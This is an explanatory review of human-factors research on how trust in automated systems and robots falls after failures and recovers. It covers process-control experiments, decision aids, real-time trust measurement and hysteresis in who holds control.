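# Fast Loss and Slow Recovery of Trust After Robot Failures, and Hysteresis in Who Has Control

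## What do trust, allocation of autonomy and hysteresis mean?

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with machines. People who supervise robots and other automated equipment often say that trust drops quickly when the machine fails and comes back slowly while it works well. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, repeat the usual shorthand for this pattern, "quick to lose, slow to gain". The pattern matters when trust affects who does a task, because one failure might then leave a robot idle long after its repair.

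A robot arm on wheels picks goods from grocery shelves and drops them into a bin. A supervisor watches it through cameras and can take over with a joystick. One morning the arm hits the edge of a shelf, and the supervisor finishes the pick with the joystick. Within the hour a technician replaces a faulty sensor, and the arm works as well as before. The supervisor still controls it with the joystick until evening. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) built a simulated version of this workplace for their experiments in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, but the faulty sensor and the supervisor's continued use of the joystick after the repair are hypothetical.

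The supervisor may have kept manual control that afternoon because they distrusted the arm. They may also have trusted it well enough but thought a person would do better, decided that switching back wasn't worth the effort, or had no chance to see that the new sensor works. A researcher who recorded only who held the joystick couldn't tell these reasons apart, so the field needs separate terms for them.

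### Trust, reliance and why they come apart

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines the supervisor's situation, called supervisory control, as one in which a person interprets events with a computer's help and sets subgoals, which a computer then tries to reach automatically. The supervisor's listed duties include planning, giving commands, monitoring, noticing failures, stepping in (by taking manual control or reprogramming) and learning from experience. The list has no separate entry for handing the task back, the step that a slow recovery of trust would delay.

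Much of this literature uses the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, which treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had operators rate their agreement from 1 to 5 with "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time". A separate item, "I was confident in my ability to complete the task", measured self-confidence, the operator's belief that they could do the job manually.

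Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour in which the operator leaves the task to the machine. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls this general behaviour "dependence" and uses "reliance" only for accepting a warning system's silence and "compliance" for heeding its alarms. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) uses "rely" in the broader sense for a machine that carries out actions itself, as the grocery arm does, and this is the sense that fits robots.

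Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. They borrow a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Whether people use a machine therefore depends on other factors besides trust. An operator may trust an autopilot but not have time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. A heavy workload can lead people to rely on a machine that they rate poorly, and some operators hand over control just to find out what the machine will do.

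Reliance also depends on the stakes, as the scoring rule used by Mangalindan and colleagues shows. A successful autonomous pick earns 3 points, a failed one loses 4, and interrupting the arm scores 0. If the supervisor thinks the arm will succeed with probability $p$, leaving it alone has an expected score of $3p - 4(1-p) = 7p - 4$. That beats interrupting only when $p$ is above 4/7, or about 57%. If a failure lost 10 points instead, the threshold would be 10/13, or about 77%. A supervisor who puts the arm's chances at 65% should therefore rely on it under the actual rule and take over under the harsher one, even though their trust is the same. Patton rightly objects to the common habit of using measures of trust and reliance interchangeably.

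Reliability is a property of the machine, the share of trials or tasks it performs correctly. It depends on conditions. Mangalindan and colleagues, for example, gave their robot arm one probability of success for clear shelves and another for shelves with obstacles. The operator sees only outcomes, not the underlying probability. An arm that works 90% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of completing ten picks without a failure, so a short run of successes after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

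### Who chooses the controller

Autonomy allocation is the decision whether the human or the robot controls the task. In the simplest arrangement, the operator decides. Parasuraman and Riley describe this arrangement when they define the use of automation as operators voluntarily switching it on or off, and Chiou and colleagues call the arrangement human-initiative control. Their operators either steered a remote robot with a joypad or clicked on a destination and let the robot drive itself there, and they pressed one button to switch between the two.

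Alternatively, the system decides. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022), a paper on hazard alerts for security staff, gives the standard terms for this distinction. Adaptable automation leaves the choice to the operator, while adaptive automation adjusts itself to the person's state, the environment or task performance. One argument for adaptive automation is that people tend to misjudge their own performance and workload, so they may not judge well when they need help.

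Allocation matters most for trust when a system assigns control based on an estimate of the operator's trust. The software of Mangalindan and colleagues treats trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and updates the probability that it is high after each trial. It uses that probability, the difficulty of the next pick and the outcome of the last one to choose whether the arm should try alone or ask for help. The supervisor can still interrupt, so both the software and the supervisor can allocate control in the same trial.

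Many adaptive systems work without estimating trust. In the mixed-initiative condition of Chiou and colleagues, the robot could also switch modes on its own, based on how its actual motion compared with a path planner's prediction. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) estimates how likely the human is to override the machine, which doesn't require knowing whether the human does so out of distrust or self-confidence. A system meant to estimate trust has to distinguish the two, because if it treats every intervention as a sign of distrust, it will misjudge a supervisor who takes over out of confidence in their own ability.

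The two arrangements also differ in how researchers can learn the rule for switching control. Suppose the robot loses control when trust falls below one level, the switch-off threshold, and regains it when trust rises above another, the switch-on threshold. If software allocates control, a designer has specified both thresholds. An operator has no written thresholds to follow, so researchers have to infer them from the operator's choices, and they may change with the operator's workload, self-confidence or sense of how serious a failure would be.

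### Three claims inside "fast loss, slow recovery"

The familiar phrase runs together three claims that can be true or false independently.

One claim is that a single failure lowers trust by more points than a single success raises it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, state this as a hypothesis about trust from moment to moment. Earlier work had often taken only a "snapshot" of trust at the end of a session, which cannot show how much each event changed it. Trust need not decline overall, even if each failure has a larger effect than each success. If each failure lowers trust by 9 points and each success raises it by 1, an operator whose robot works nine times out of ten will, on average, stay where they started.

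Another claim is that trust may fall by more points per minute than it later regains. This can happen even when failures and successes change trust by the same amount. Suppose every failure lowers trust by 5 points and every success raises it by 5. A faulty arm fails once a minute, so trust falls by 5 points a minute. After the repair, the wary supervisor lets the arm try only once every five minutes. Each try succeeds, so trust rises by 1 point a minute. The rates differ only because the arm tries less often after the repair.

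The strongest claim is that trust never returns to its former level. For example, it might fall from 80 to 50, then rise to 70, quickly or slowly, and stay there. This is hard to establish because if an experiment ends while ratings are still rising, researchers can't tell whether recovery is incomplete or just slow. The term "trust asymmetry" fits most naturally when a failure lowers trust by more, or faster, than a success raises it. Incomplete recovery is also an asymmetry, but between the level of trust before the failure and the level after recovery.

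Inertia is something else again. It means that present trust depends on past trust, so that any change takes time to work through, upwards or downwards. A simple rule captures it:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + a\,(R_k - T_k)$$

Here $T_k$ is trust at trial $k$, $R_k$ is the machine's reliability at that trial, both on a scale from 0 to 100, and $a$ is the fraction of the gap between them that trust closes each time. Suppose $a$ is 0.1 and a fault cuts reliability from 90 to 50. Trust drops by 4 points, then 3.6, then 3.24, and is halfway down after about seven trials. If the machine is repaired once trust has settled at 50, trust rises by the same amounts. An observer who measured only from the repair onward would report a slow recovery and might never notice that the loss had been just as slow.

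Unequal steps in trust do not by themselves show that a person gives failures extra weight. If people react to single outcomes instead of to reliability itself, we can replace $R_k$ with a score of 100 for a success and 0 for a failure. Starting from a trust of 90, a success then adds 1 point and a failure removes 9, the same steps as in the earlier example. The rule closes a tenth of the gap in both cases, but the gap is larger after a failure because 90 is further from 0 than from 100.

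### Lag and lasting history dependence

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on when the room cools below 18 °C and off when the room warms above 22 °C. At 20 °C, the heater is off if the room has cooled from 23 °C and on if it has warmed from 17 °C. Engineers use two thresholds because, with only one, small temperature fluctuations around it would keep switching the heater on and off.

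Control of a robot can work like the heater. Suppose the human takes control when trust falls to 60 and gives it back to the robot when trust rises to 80. Suppose also, for simplicity, that trust matches reliability exactly. If reliability falls from 95% to 50% and then recovers, the robot is in control at 70% on the way down, but the human is in control at 70% on the way up because trust has not yet returned to 80. Who has control at 70% therefore depends entirely on what happened before.

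Inertia can produce something that looks similar. If reliability falls and then rises by one point per trial under the rule above, with $a$ at 0.1, trust ends up trailing it by about 10 points. When reliability passes 70, trust is near 80 on the way down and near 60 on the way back up, so a plot of trust against reliability traces a loop. But if reliability changes by only one point per hundred trials, the gap shrinks to a tenth of a point and the loop almost disappears. The thermostat's loop would stay the same even if the room took a week to go through the same temperature change.

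Some writers call both of these hysteresis and label the lag "rate-dependent". Faraj Rabbah and Chow (2020), in *The Impact of Multistability on Hysteresis Arising in Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, apply a stricter test, counting a loop as hysteresis only if it persists as the input cycles up and down more and more slowly. *Hysteresis in the Linearized Landau-Lifshitz Equation* (2015), a paper on magnetism, contains the same test and an example of a loop that fails it. Faraj Rabbah and Chow also explain that a loop persists only if the system has more than one stable equilibrium, meaning more than one state in which it could settle while the input stays fixed. The inertia rule has only one, because if reliability stays constant, trust settles at that value and the effect of its earlier level fades.

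Lasting hysteresis involves what *Realization of Arbitrary Hysteresis by a Low-dimensional Gradient Flow* (2015) calls persistent memory. In its idealised form, only certain past highs and lows of the input can affect the future, no matter how long ago they occurred. For the robot with two thresholds, it matters only whether trust has ever fallen below 60 and whether it has since risen above 80. The robot therefore loses its job if trust dips to 59, and doesn't get it back until trust passes 80, however long that takes, whereas a dip to 61 has no lasting effect.

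The trust literature does not always use this stricter definition. Lee and See describe hysteresis as a delayed response that depends on the direction of the change. Their description includes trust that falls fast and recovers slowly but fully. If such trust has a single resting point for each level of reliability, it would fail the slow-cycle test. Slow recovery alone is therefore not enough to show lasting hysteresis. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to change reliability slowly compared with the pace at which trust adjusts, or hold reliability steady and wait for trust to settle.

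A worked model of control switching can test whether unequal responses to success and failure are enough to produce lasting hysteresis. A different possible cause is mode-dependent information, which is evidence about the automation that the operator gets only while it is in control. Lee and See point out that operators can watch some kinds of automation without relying on them, such as a display that marks possible targets. But operators can judge automation that carries out an action only while it is in control, as with the automatic pump controllers in the simulated pasteurisation plants of the early 1990s. A supervisor who trusts the repaired grocery arm uses it, sees it succeed and goes on trusting it, while one who distrusts it leaves it parked and sees nothing that could change their mind. This difference in trust can last indefinitely, even if their arms are equally reliable.

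## What did the process-control experiments find?

The claim that trust changes more after a failure than after a success goes back to a few experiments with simulated industrial plants. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites three papers for it, two by John Lee and Neville Moray from 1992 and 1994 and one from a Berlin laboratory in 2012. In all the experiments, volunteers supervised a mostly automated process and stepped in when something went wrong.

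Lee and Moray's plant pasteurised orange juice, heating it enough to kill microbes. It had two pumps and a heater, each of which the operator could set to automatic or manual. This gave eight ways to divide the work between person and machine, and an operator who distrusted one pump could take over only that pump. Performance was the plant's output as a share of its input. At the end of every trial, the operator rated their trust from 1 to 10.

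### Signs of incompetence

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested a theory of trust by Muir in two experiments with a plant of this kind. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023), the theory treats trust as the sum of three expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that the machine will perform competently, and that it will meet its responsibilities. Competence mattered most to the operators' ratings. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

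So operators were judging how the machine behaved as well as what the plant produced. If a pump delivers the wrong amount and the operator makes up for it elsewhere, the juice comes out fine, but the operator may still trust the pump less. A model that predicted trust from output alone would not predict that drop.

Operators who came to distrust one function of a component also trusted another function of the same component less, but their distrust didn't spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. These experiments used pumps, so applying the result to robots is a guess. If it does apply, people might trust a grocery arm's driving less after it drops goods, even if it has never made a driving error, but they wouldn't lose trust in a second arm in the next aisle.

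With a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. Trust correlated closely with use. Operators used automation they trusted and watched it less, and they took manual control when they distrusted it. The correlation doesn't show which came first, because an operator who uses a good controller also gets more evidence that it is good.

One part of this work did not replicate. Muir and Moray had reported that trust rests first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the original procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The new operators also used automatic control more than manual, unlike the earlier ones. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as "failed" on its page for *Trust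 in automation. Part II*. That rating concerns what trust is based on and leaves open whether a sign of incompetence lowers trust. But the shift towards automatic control suggests that operators' habits in the 1990s may be a poor guide to how often people today would take over.

### Two faults in sixty trials

Later authors cite Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment more than any other as evidence that trust falls sharply after a fault. Each operator completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. A pump stopped responding accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and fell steeply after each fault.

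*Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed in draft, explains that a fault made the plant deliver a different value from the one the operator had set. With a fault of 35%, a pump set to 14 would deliver about 9 or about 19. Faults came in four sizes, 15, 20, 30 and 35%, each the average of a randomly varying error, so the operator saw the pump's output fluctuate. By this description, the fault was in how the pump responded to its setting. A rating of trust in such a system covers the equipment as well as the automatic controller, and an operator might well give a lower rating without thinking that a person would do better.

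*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the dissertation behind both papers, reports that the effects of "transient and continuous faults" spread over several trials. Faults began only twice, so one of them must have lasted beyond its first trial, presumably the one at trial 40. If trust did not fully return after that fault began, this would not show that distrust outlasts a fault, because the pump was still faulty. Only the transient fault cleanly tests recovery, and each operator experienced it once.

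These results are weak evidence for a general law. There were only two fault onsets in 60 trials, and the first came after 25 trials without a fault, so the effect of a failure can't be separated from the effect of surprise. Raeth and Reising also note that the operators were inexperienced. People who have run real plants for years might react more calmly to an erratic pump.

### The trust transfer function

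Lee and Moray first fitted an ordinary regression, which predicted trust from the fault and the performance of the current trial. It had no memory. They then used time-series analysis to build what they called a trust transfer function, a rule that turns a history of faults and performance into a history of trust. Raeth and Reising print it with its coefficients:

$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.740(0.400)\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.062(0.210)\,P_{t-1}$$

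Here $T$ is trust on the scale from 1 to 10, $P$ is performance from 0 to 100, and $F$ is a code for fault size, from 0 (no fault) to 4 (a 35% fault). The subscript $t$ marks the current trial and $t-1$ the one before. The full model also has a random term for everything else that affects a rating.

- $0.570\,T_{t-1}$ carries over 57% of the previous trial's trust. This is the inertia.
- $-0.740\,F_t$ is the immediate cost of a fault. The smallest fault takes off 0.74 points and the largest 2.96.
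- $+0.740(0.400)\,F_{t-1}$ gives back 40% of that cost on the next trial. The plus sign looks odd at first, as if operators were rewarding last trial's fault. What it does is cancel part of the loss that the first term has carried over.
- $0.062\,P_t$ adds 0.62 points for every ten points of performance.
- $-0.062(0.210)\,P_{t-1}$ takes about a fifth of that back a trial later, in the same way.

If performance stays at 80 and there is no fault, trust under the equation settles at 0.062 × 0.79 × 80 / 0.43, or 9.11. If the largest fault then occurs for one trial, with performance held at 80 to isolate the fault's effect, trust drops by 2.96, to 6.15. On the next trial, the carry-over would leave a loss of 1.69, but the third term adds back 1.18, so the loss is 0.50 and trust is 8.61. The loss then shrinks by 43% per trial, and trust rises to 8.83, 8.95 and 9.02 over the next three trials.

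In this case, trust falls sharply but recovers quickly, regaining five-sixths of the loss after one good trial. It falls slightly further when the fault also hurts juice production. If performance dips from 80 to 60 on the faulty trial and then returns to 80, trust falls to 4.91 and is back at 8.16 one trial later.

A lasting fault shows the equation's structure more clearly. The table gives trust after the largest fault begins, with performance again held at 80, and then after a repair made once trust has settled.

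| Trials since the change | Trust after the fault begins | Trust after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.11 | 4.98 |
| 1 | 6.15 | 7.94 |
| 2 | 5.65 | 8.45 |
| 3 | 5.36 | 8.73 |
| 4 | 5.20 | 8.90 |
| 5 | 5.11 | 8.99 |

In the two columns, the fault removes 2.96 points on its first trial, 0.50 on the second and 0.29 on the third, and the repair restores the same amounts in the same order. This would be true whatever the coefficients were, because a linear equation responds equally and oppositely to the arrival and removal of an input. In terms of the simple inertia rule, $a$ is 0.43 in both directions.

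The equation therefore can't be evidence that trust is lost faster than it returns. Lee and Moray could have fitted it to operators whose trust recovered more slowly than it fell, and it would still have come out symmetrical, with the difference left over as error. It does show that, for this plant, a fault has a large effect on trust compared with ordinary changes in output. In the trial where it occurs, the smallest fault lowers trust as much as a 12-point drop in performance, and the largest as much as a 48-point drop.

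The equation can also make trust look slow to gain. Suppose an operator gets better with practice and performance climbs by one point a trial. Once the climb is under way, trust rises by about 0.11 points a trial, so it takes 26 trials to gain what the largest fault removes in one. The operator's reactions are symmetric here, and trust rises more slowly than it falls because performance improves gradually while the fault arrives all at once. In a plot of trust over 60 trials, this slow initial growth should not be confused with recovery after a failure, which takes a trial or two in the same equation.

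Like the simple inertia rule, the equation has a single resting level, so a fault that is over has no permanent effect on trust. Raeth and Reising report Moray's explanation that adding values from two or three trials back did not improve the fit, and that people in this experiment did not use more than "one back". Older events still had an influence through the previous trial's trust, which already reflected them.

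At the extreme, with performance at 100 and no fault, the equation predicts that trust will settle at 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10, so the coefficients are safer for tracing changes than for predicting levels. The fault codes are also unevenly spaced (the step from 2 to 3 covers ten percentage points, the other two only five each), but the equation lowers trust by 0.74 points for every step. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why trust should be a linear combination of these terms, and that it depends on definitions of fault and performance specific to this experiment.

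Raeth and Reising wanted to use the equation for fighter pilots whose decision aids fail in combat, and they thought that trust, once lost, should return more slowly and less fully. The equation did not produce this behaviour, so they added a ceiling on recovery, between 5 and 10, that depends on past faults, past performance and danger. The ceiling was a conjecture, and they say many other formulas could have had the same effect.

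### Trust against self-confidence

A fall in trust matters for control only if the operator then takes over. Lee's dissertation contains three further experiments with the semi-automatic plant, and Lee and Moray's 1994 paper grew out of this work. They proposed that the choice of mode depends on trust minus self-confidence.

Take an operator who rates trust at 8 and self-confidence at 6. The difference favours the automatic controller. If a fault cuts trust to 5, the difference turns negative and the operator should take over. A colleague with the same trust but a self-confidence of 3 should stay with the automatic controller through the same fault. An operator who practises by hand for the rest of the day may meanwhile raise their self-confidence to 7, and then trust has to climb above 7, where 6 would have been enough before, to favour the controller again. (The numbers are invented. Gao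 and Lee later built a dynamic model on this comparison.)

In the second experiment, Lee fitted a time-series model of this kind to the operators' use of the three automatic controllers. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. These figures are high for behaviour, but trust accounts for only part of them. Individual bias is a standing preference for one mode, and operators who always favour manual control are easy to predict whatever happens to their trust. An autoregressive model also predicts use from earlier use, and people who used a controller on the last trial will mostly use it on the next.

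The third experiment gave the same result under different fault conditions and linked the biases to operators' general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators checked on untrusted automation more often, which agrees with Muir and Moray. This matters for the recovery of trust because an operator who distrusts a controller but leaves it running will notice if it has improved.

In a conference paper from the same project, *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when disturbances disrupted manual control. Some kept control by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. The two situations aren't fully comparable, because operators had no choice when automatic control was impossible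 but could keep trying when manual control went badly. Even so, if operators had simply compared their trust in the automation with their self-confidence, many more should have switched to automatic control, unless their self-confidence survived their own poor results.

Victor Riley, who also studied how pilots use automation, suggested a reason in comments on Raeth and Reising's report. If a pilot can do the task by hand and the automation only saves effort, its failure matters more to the pilot than its recovery, so the pilot will be quick to shut it off and slow to turn it back on. If he is right, the delay could come from how little the pilot gains by switching back, even if trust has fully recovered.

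Two later process-control experiments in *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in equivalent situations. In the first, trust was related to who got the task with both kinds of partner, but the relationship was weaker when the partner was a person.

### One wrong diagnosis among twenty

The Berlin experiments tested automated advice instead of pump control. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, simulated the life-support system of a space capsule. Occasionally a valve or sensor broke, and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. If the participant confirmed it, the aid also carried out the repair. Participants could first check the diagnosis by opening the relevant tank levels, flow readings and history graphs. They could therefore find out whether the aid was right without relying on it, which an operator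 could not do with a pump controller that was not in use.

The life-support system broke down regularly as part of the task, but the aid itself failed only when it gave a wrong diagnosis, which happened once or twice per person.

The second of the two experiments had 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. All had heard in training that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check its diagnoses. The analysis of trust over time uses two of the groups, 44 people. Both groups worked through four 30-minute blocks in which the aid correctly diagnosed 20 breakdowns, five per block. Both also got a wrong diagnosis at the very end, and one group got another at the very beginning. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end of the session, with the question hidden among 17 others.

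In the group without an early failure, trust started fairly high and rose over the first three blocks. The wrong diagnosis at the end lowered it to slightly below its starting level, so one failure undid the gains from 20 correct diagnoses. In the other group, trust was still clearly down after the first block, although the aid had been right five times since its failure. It rose slowly over the next two blocks but never reached the first group's level. The second failure lowered it again, by less than the first had.

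Manzey and colleagues conclude that it took about 20 good experiences to make up for one early failure. That number is imprecise because of when participants rated their trust. The last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses, and the next came after the second failure, so nobody measured trust at 20. The first rating after the early failure came only after five correct diagnoses, when participants may already have regained some trust. They write that participants regained their initial level of trust, but trust had meanwhile risen in the group that saw no failure, so whether trust recovered depends on the comparison.

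They call the result consistent with Lee and Moray's. The direction is the same, but in the 1992 equation most of the trust lost after a one-trial fault returns by the next trial, whereas here that took 15 diagnoses or more. The two counts are in different units, because a trial in the juice plant was a whole run with many adjustments and a diagnosis is a single event. The kind of failure may also contribute to the difference. An operator can see a pump wander and correct for it, but when an aid that has always been right gives a wrong diagnosis, the operator has less idea of when to expect the next error.

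Manzey and colleagues explain their results with two feedback loops. In the positive loop, good advice raises trust, and trust leads people to check less. As long as the aid is right, skipping checks does no harm, so people check even less. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust, and people check more again. They assumed beforehand that the negative loop is much stronger.

The trust ratings fit this picture better than the behaviour does. Participants with an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, against 92.0% for those without one. This difference lasted the whole session and is the most interesting finding about history dependence. Both groups had the same aid, equally reliable for 20 diagnoses in a row, but they still used it differently two hours after one group saw a wrong diagnosis, even though trust had largely recovered. However,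 the positive loop requires checking to decline from block to block, and it did not decline significantly in either group.

The final wrong diagnosis tested whether the extra checking helped people catch the aid's mistakes. Across all four groups, 9 of the 44 people who had never seen the aid fail accepted it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Nearly all of that difference comes from the two groups that worked for only one block, where 6 of the 22 people who had never seen a failure accepted the diagnosis and none of the 22 who had seen one did. In the groups that had seen 20 correct diagnoses, 3 of 22 and 2 of 22 accepted it. With so few errors, it is unclear whether the protection had worn off or the groups were too small to show it. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, had presented the same experiment at a conference in 2010, so the two papers count as one piece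 of evidence.

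## What did moment-to-moment trust measurement with robots show?

Lee and Moray's operators rated their trust once per trial, and the Berlin participants rated theirs about every half hour. A mobile robot can take a wrong turn, correct itself and drive well again within a couple of minutes, so ratings that far apart would miss most of what happened. In the early 2010s, some robotics researchers began asking people about their trust while the robot was still moving.

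A questionnaire given after the run can miss an earlier fall in trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated their trust at nine points over two tasks. Average trust was 65.3 after they read a short document about the robot, 76.5 after it completed its first job, 57.0 after it failed, and 65.6 after it apologised with a sad face. A second failure and apology followed in another task, and trust ended at 61.0. A researcher with only the first and last ratings would see a loss of 4.3 points and miss the 19.5-point drop after the first failure.

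Memory can also distort answers to the questionnaire, because people tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of an experience (the primacy-recency effect). If a robot drives badly for two minutes and well for the next ten, the operator may answer mainly from the good ending. The questionnaire can miss a fall in trust even if the operator remembers everything perfectly, because an operator whose trust fell and then fully returned will truthfully answer that they trust the robot.

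### Driving a robot that gets worse partway through

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) set out to record changes in trust as they happened. They built on an earlier experiment, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), in which people operated a real robot on a slalom course. People could let the robot drive autonomously or switch to a shared mode, in which they and the robot steered together. The researchers deliberately made the workload high, so that drivers needed the autonomous mode to finish in time and do a secondary task.

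In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues made the robot's autonomous mode less reliable at preset places on the course, where it took wrong turns. After each wrong turn, the driver heard an audio message giving the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty. The researchers used four patterns of reliability. Reliability stayed constant in pattern A and dropped early in the run in B, in the middle in C, and late in D.

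The 2013 experiment kept the four patterns and added repeated prompts during the run for drivers to report whether their trust had gone up or down. According to *Designing Robots for Humans*, a talk by co-author Yanco, drivers also had to follow the correct path, avoid hitting objects, complete a camera placement task and finish as quickly as possible, and their pay depended on how well they did. Twelve people drove without extra information. Another sixteen saw an indicator of the robot's confidence in its own performance, with eight people using each of two designs.

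### The area under the trust curve

Desai and colleagues needed a single number for a whole run that would register a fall even if trust later recovered. They plotted trust over time and took the area under the curve. If $T_0, T_1, \dots, T_n$ are the trust levels at prompts spaced $\Delta t$ apart, the area is

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{T_{i-1} + T_i}{2}\,\Delta t$$

Dividing it by the length of the run gives the average trust. The table below shows three invented ten-minute runs, with trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

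| Run | 0 min | 2 min | 4 min | 6 min | 8 min | 10 min | Area | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 700 | 70 |
| Early failure | 70 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 500 | 50 |
| Late failure | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 660 | 66 |

The first two runs end at the same trust level, so a questionnaire at the end would show no difference between them. The areas differ by 200 because the second operator trusted the robot less for most of the run.

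The third run shows a weakness of the measure. Trust falls by 40 points after both the early and the late failure. The early failure looks worse by area because trust stays low for eight more minutes while it recovers, but the late failure looks worse in the final rating because the run stops before trust can recover. Neither the area nor the final rating shows how strongly the operator reacted to the failure itself.

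### Early failures and inertia

Desai and colleagues found that early drops in reliability lowered trust during the run, but that the questionnaire given afterwards masked this loss. According to Yanco, early drops affected real-time trust differently from middle or late ones. They also found inertia in trust.

The second finding may partly explain the first. If trust takes a long time to return, an early fall lowers more of the curve than a late one, as in the invented runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that operators lose trust in ways that a questionnaire at the end misses, but weaker evidence that early failures are especially damaging. To test whether they are, a researcher would have to compare how far trust falls in the first minute or so of early and late bad periods.

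In the 2012 experiment, when reliability had dropped early and a warning led drivers to leave the autonomous mode, they took longer to switch and let more warnings pass first. Their behaviour therefore doesn't suggest a stronger immediate reaction to early failures either. Kaniarasu and colleagues infer that people are slower to recognise a drop near the start. A driver who has seen the robot work for only a minute has little to compare the wrong turns with. However, only 11 of the 125 mode switches in the early-drop runs followed a warning, so this result is based on very few events.

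Across the three patterns with a drop, 39 of 400 switches followed a warning. Drivers changed modes mostly for other reasons, so the number of switches alone is a poor substitute for asking about trust. Kaniarasu and colleagues wanted a substitute because surveys tend to disrupt the task. They proposed two measures that a robot could record itself: the number of warnings before a switch and the time from the last warning to the switch.

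More warnings before a switch correlated with lower trust in the survey after the run (−0.40), but also with more time in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that drivers of a robot that kept failing couldn't tell its mistakes from their own and settled for the easier way of driving. In the same experiment, Desai and colleagues found that people tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

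Yanco reports that the confidence indicator in the 2013 experiment also changed how people relied on the robot, but made no difference to their trust. With the indicator, they made better decisions about when to use each mode, but switched modes more often and had a higher workload. She recommends showing the indicator only while the robot is failing.

The finding of no difference in trust is uncertain. Each design had only eight users, and drivers with an indicator averaged 22 years old while those without one averaged 37, so age could have hidden an effect or produced one. A summary of the wider project on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the opposite result, that feedback on the robot's status can improve trust. It also lists a finding that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation around it. This may be because operators who don't notice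 a mistake have no reason to report lower trust.

### One failure three times, or three different failures

Every failure in these driving experiments was a wrong turn. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, asked whether it matters if a robot repeats one mistake or makes several different ones. Fifty-four people, mostly students and university staff, each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot placed four of the seven pieces and the person placed three. The robot worked correctly in puzzles 1, 3 and 5 and failed once in each of puzzles 2, 4 and 6.

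The researchers programmed three kinds of failure. In a freezing failure, the robot stopped for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper. In a planning failure, it put a triangle where the parallelogram belonged. In a grasping failure, it didn't close its gripper fully and then made the movements for placing a piece it wasn't holding. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each failure once.

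The robot also reacted in one of three ways, and everyone saw each reaction once. With no awareness, it carried on as if nothing had happened. With partial awareness, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any repairs. With full awareness, it named its mistake, apologised and corrected planning and grasping failures itself.

Participants rated their trust after puzzles 1, 2, 4 and 6, using four items on a 1-to-7 scale. Average trust was 6.66 after the first puzzle, which had no failure, and 5.69 after the first failure. After the second failure, it rose slightly for people who saw the same mistake again and fell slightly for people who saw a new one. By the third failure, trust in both groups was close to its level after the first failure.

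In their abstract, Tabatabaei and colleagues write that repeating one kind of failure reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than varied failures did. For trust, the difference was not significant overall (p = 0.36) or after either the second or the third failure. For perceived intelligence, the difference just reached significance after the second failure but was gone by the third. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people trust a robot less when its failures vary, though it makes sense that they would read varied failures as a sign of wider trouble.

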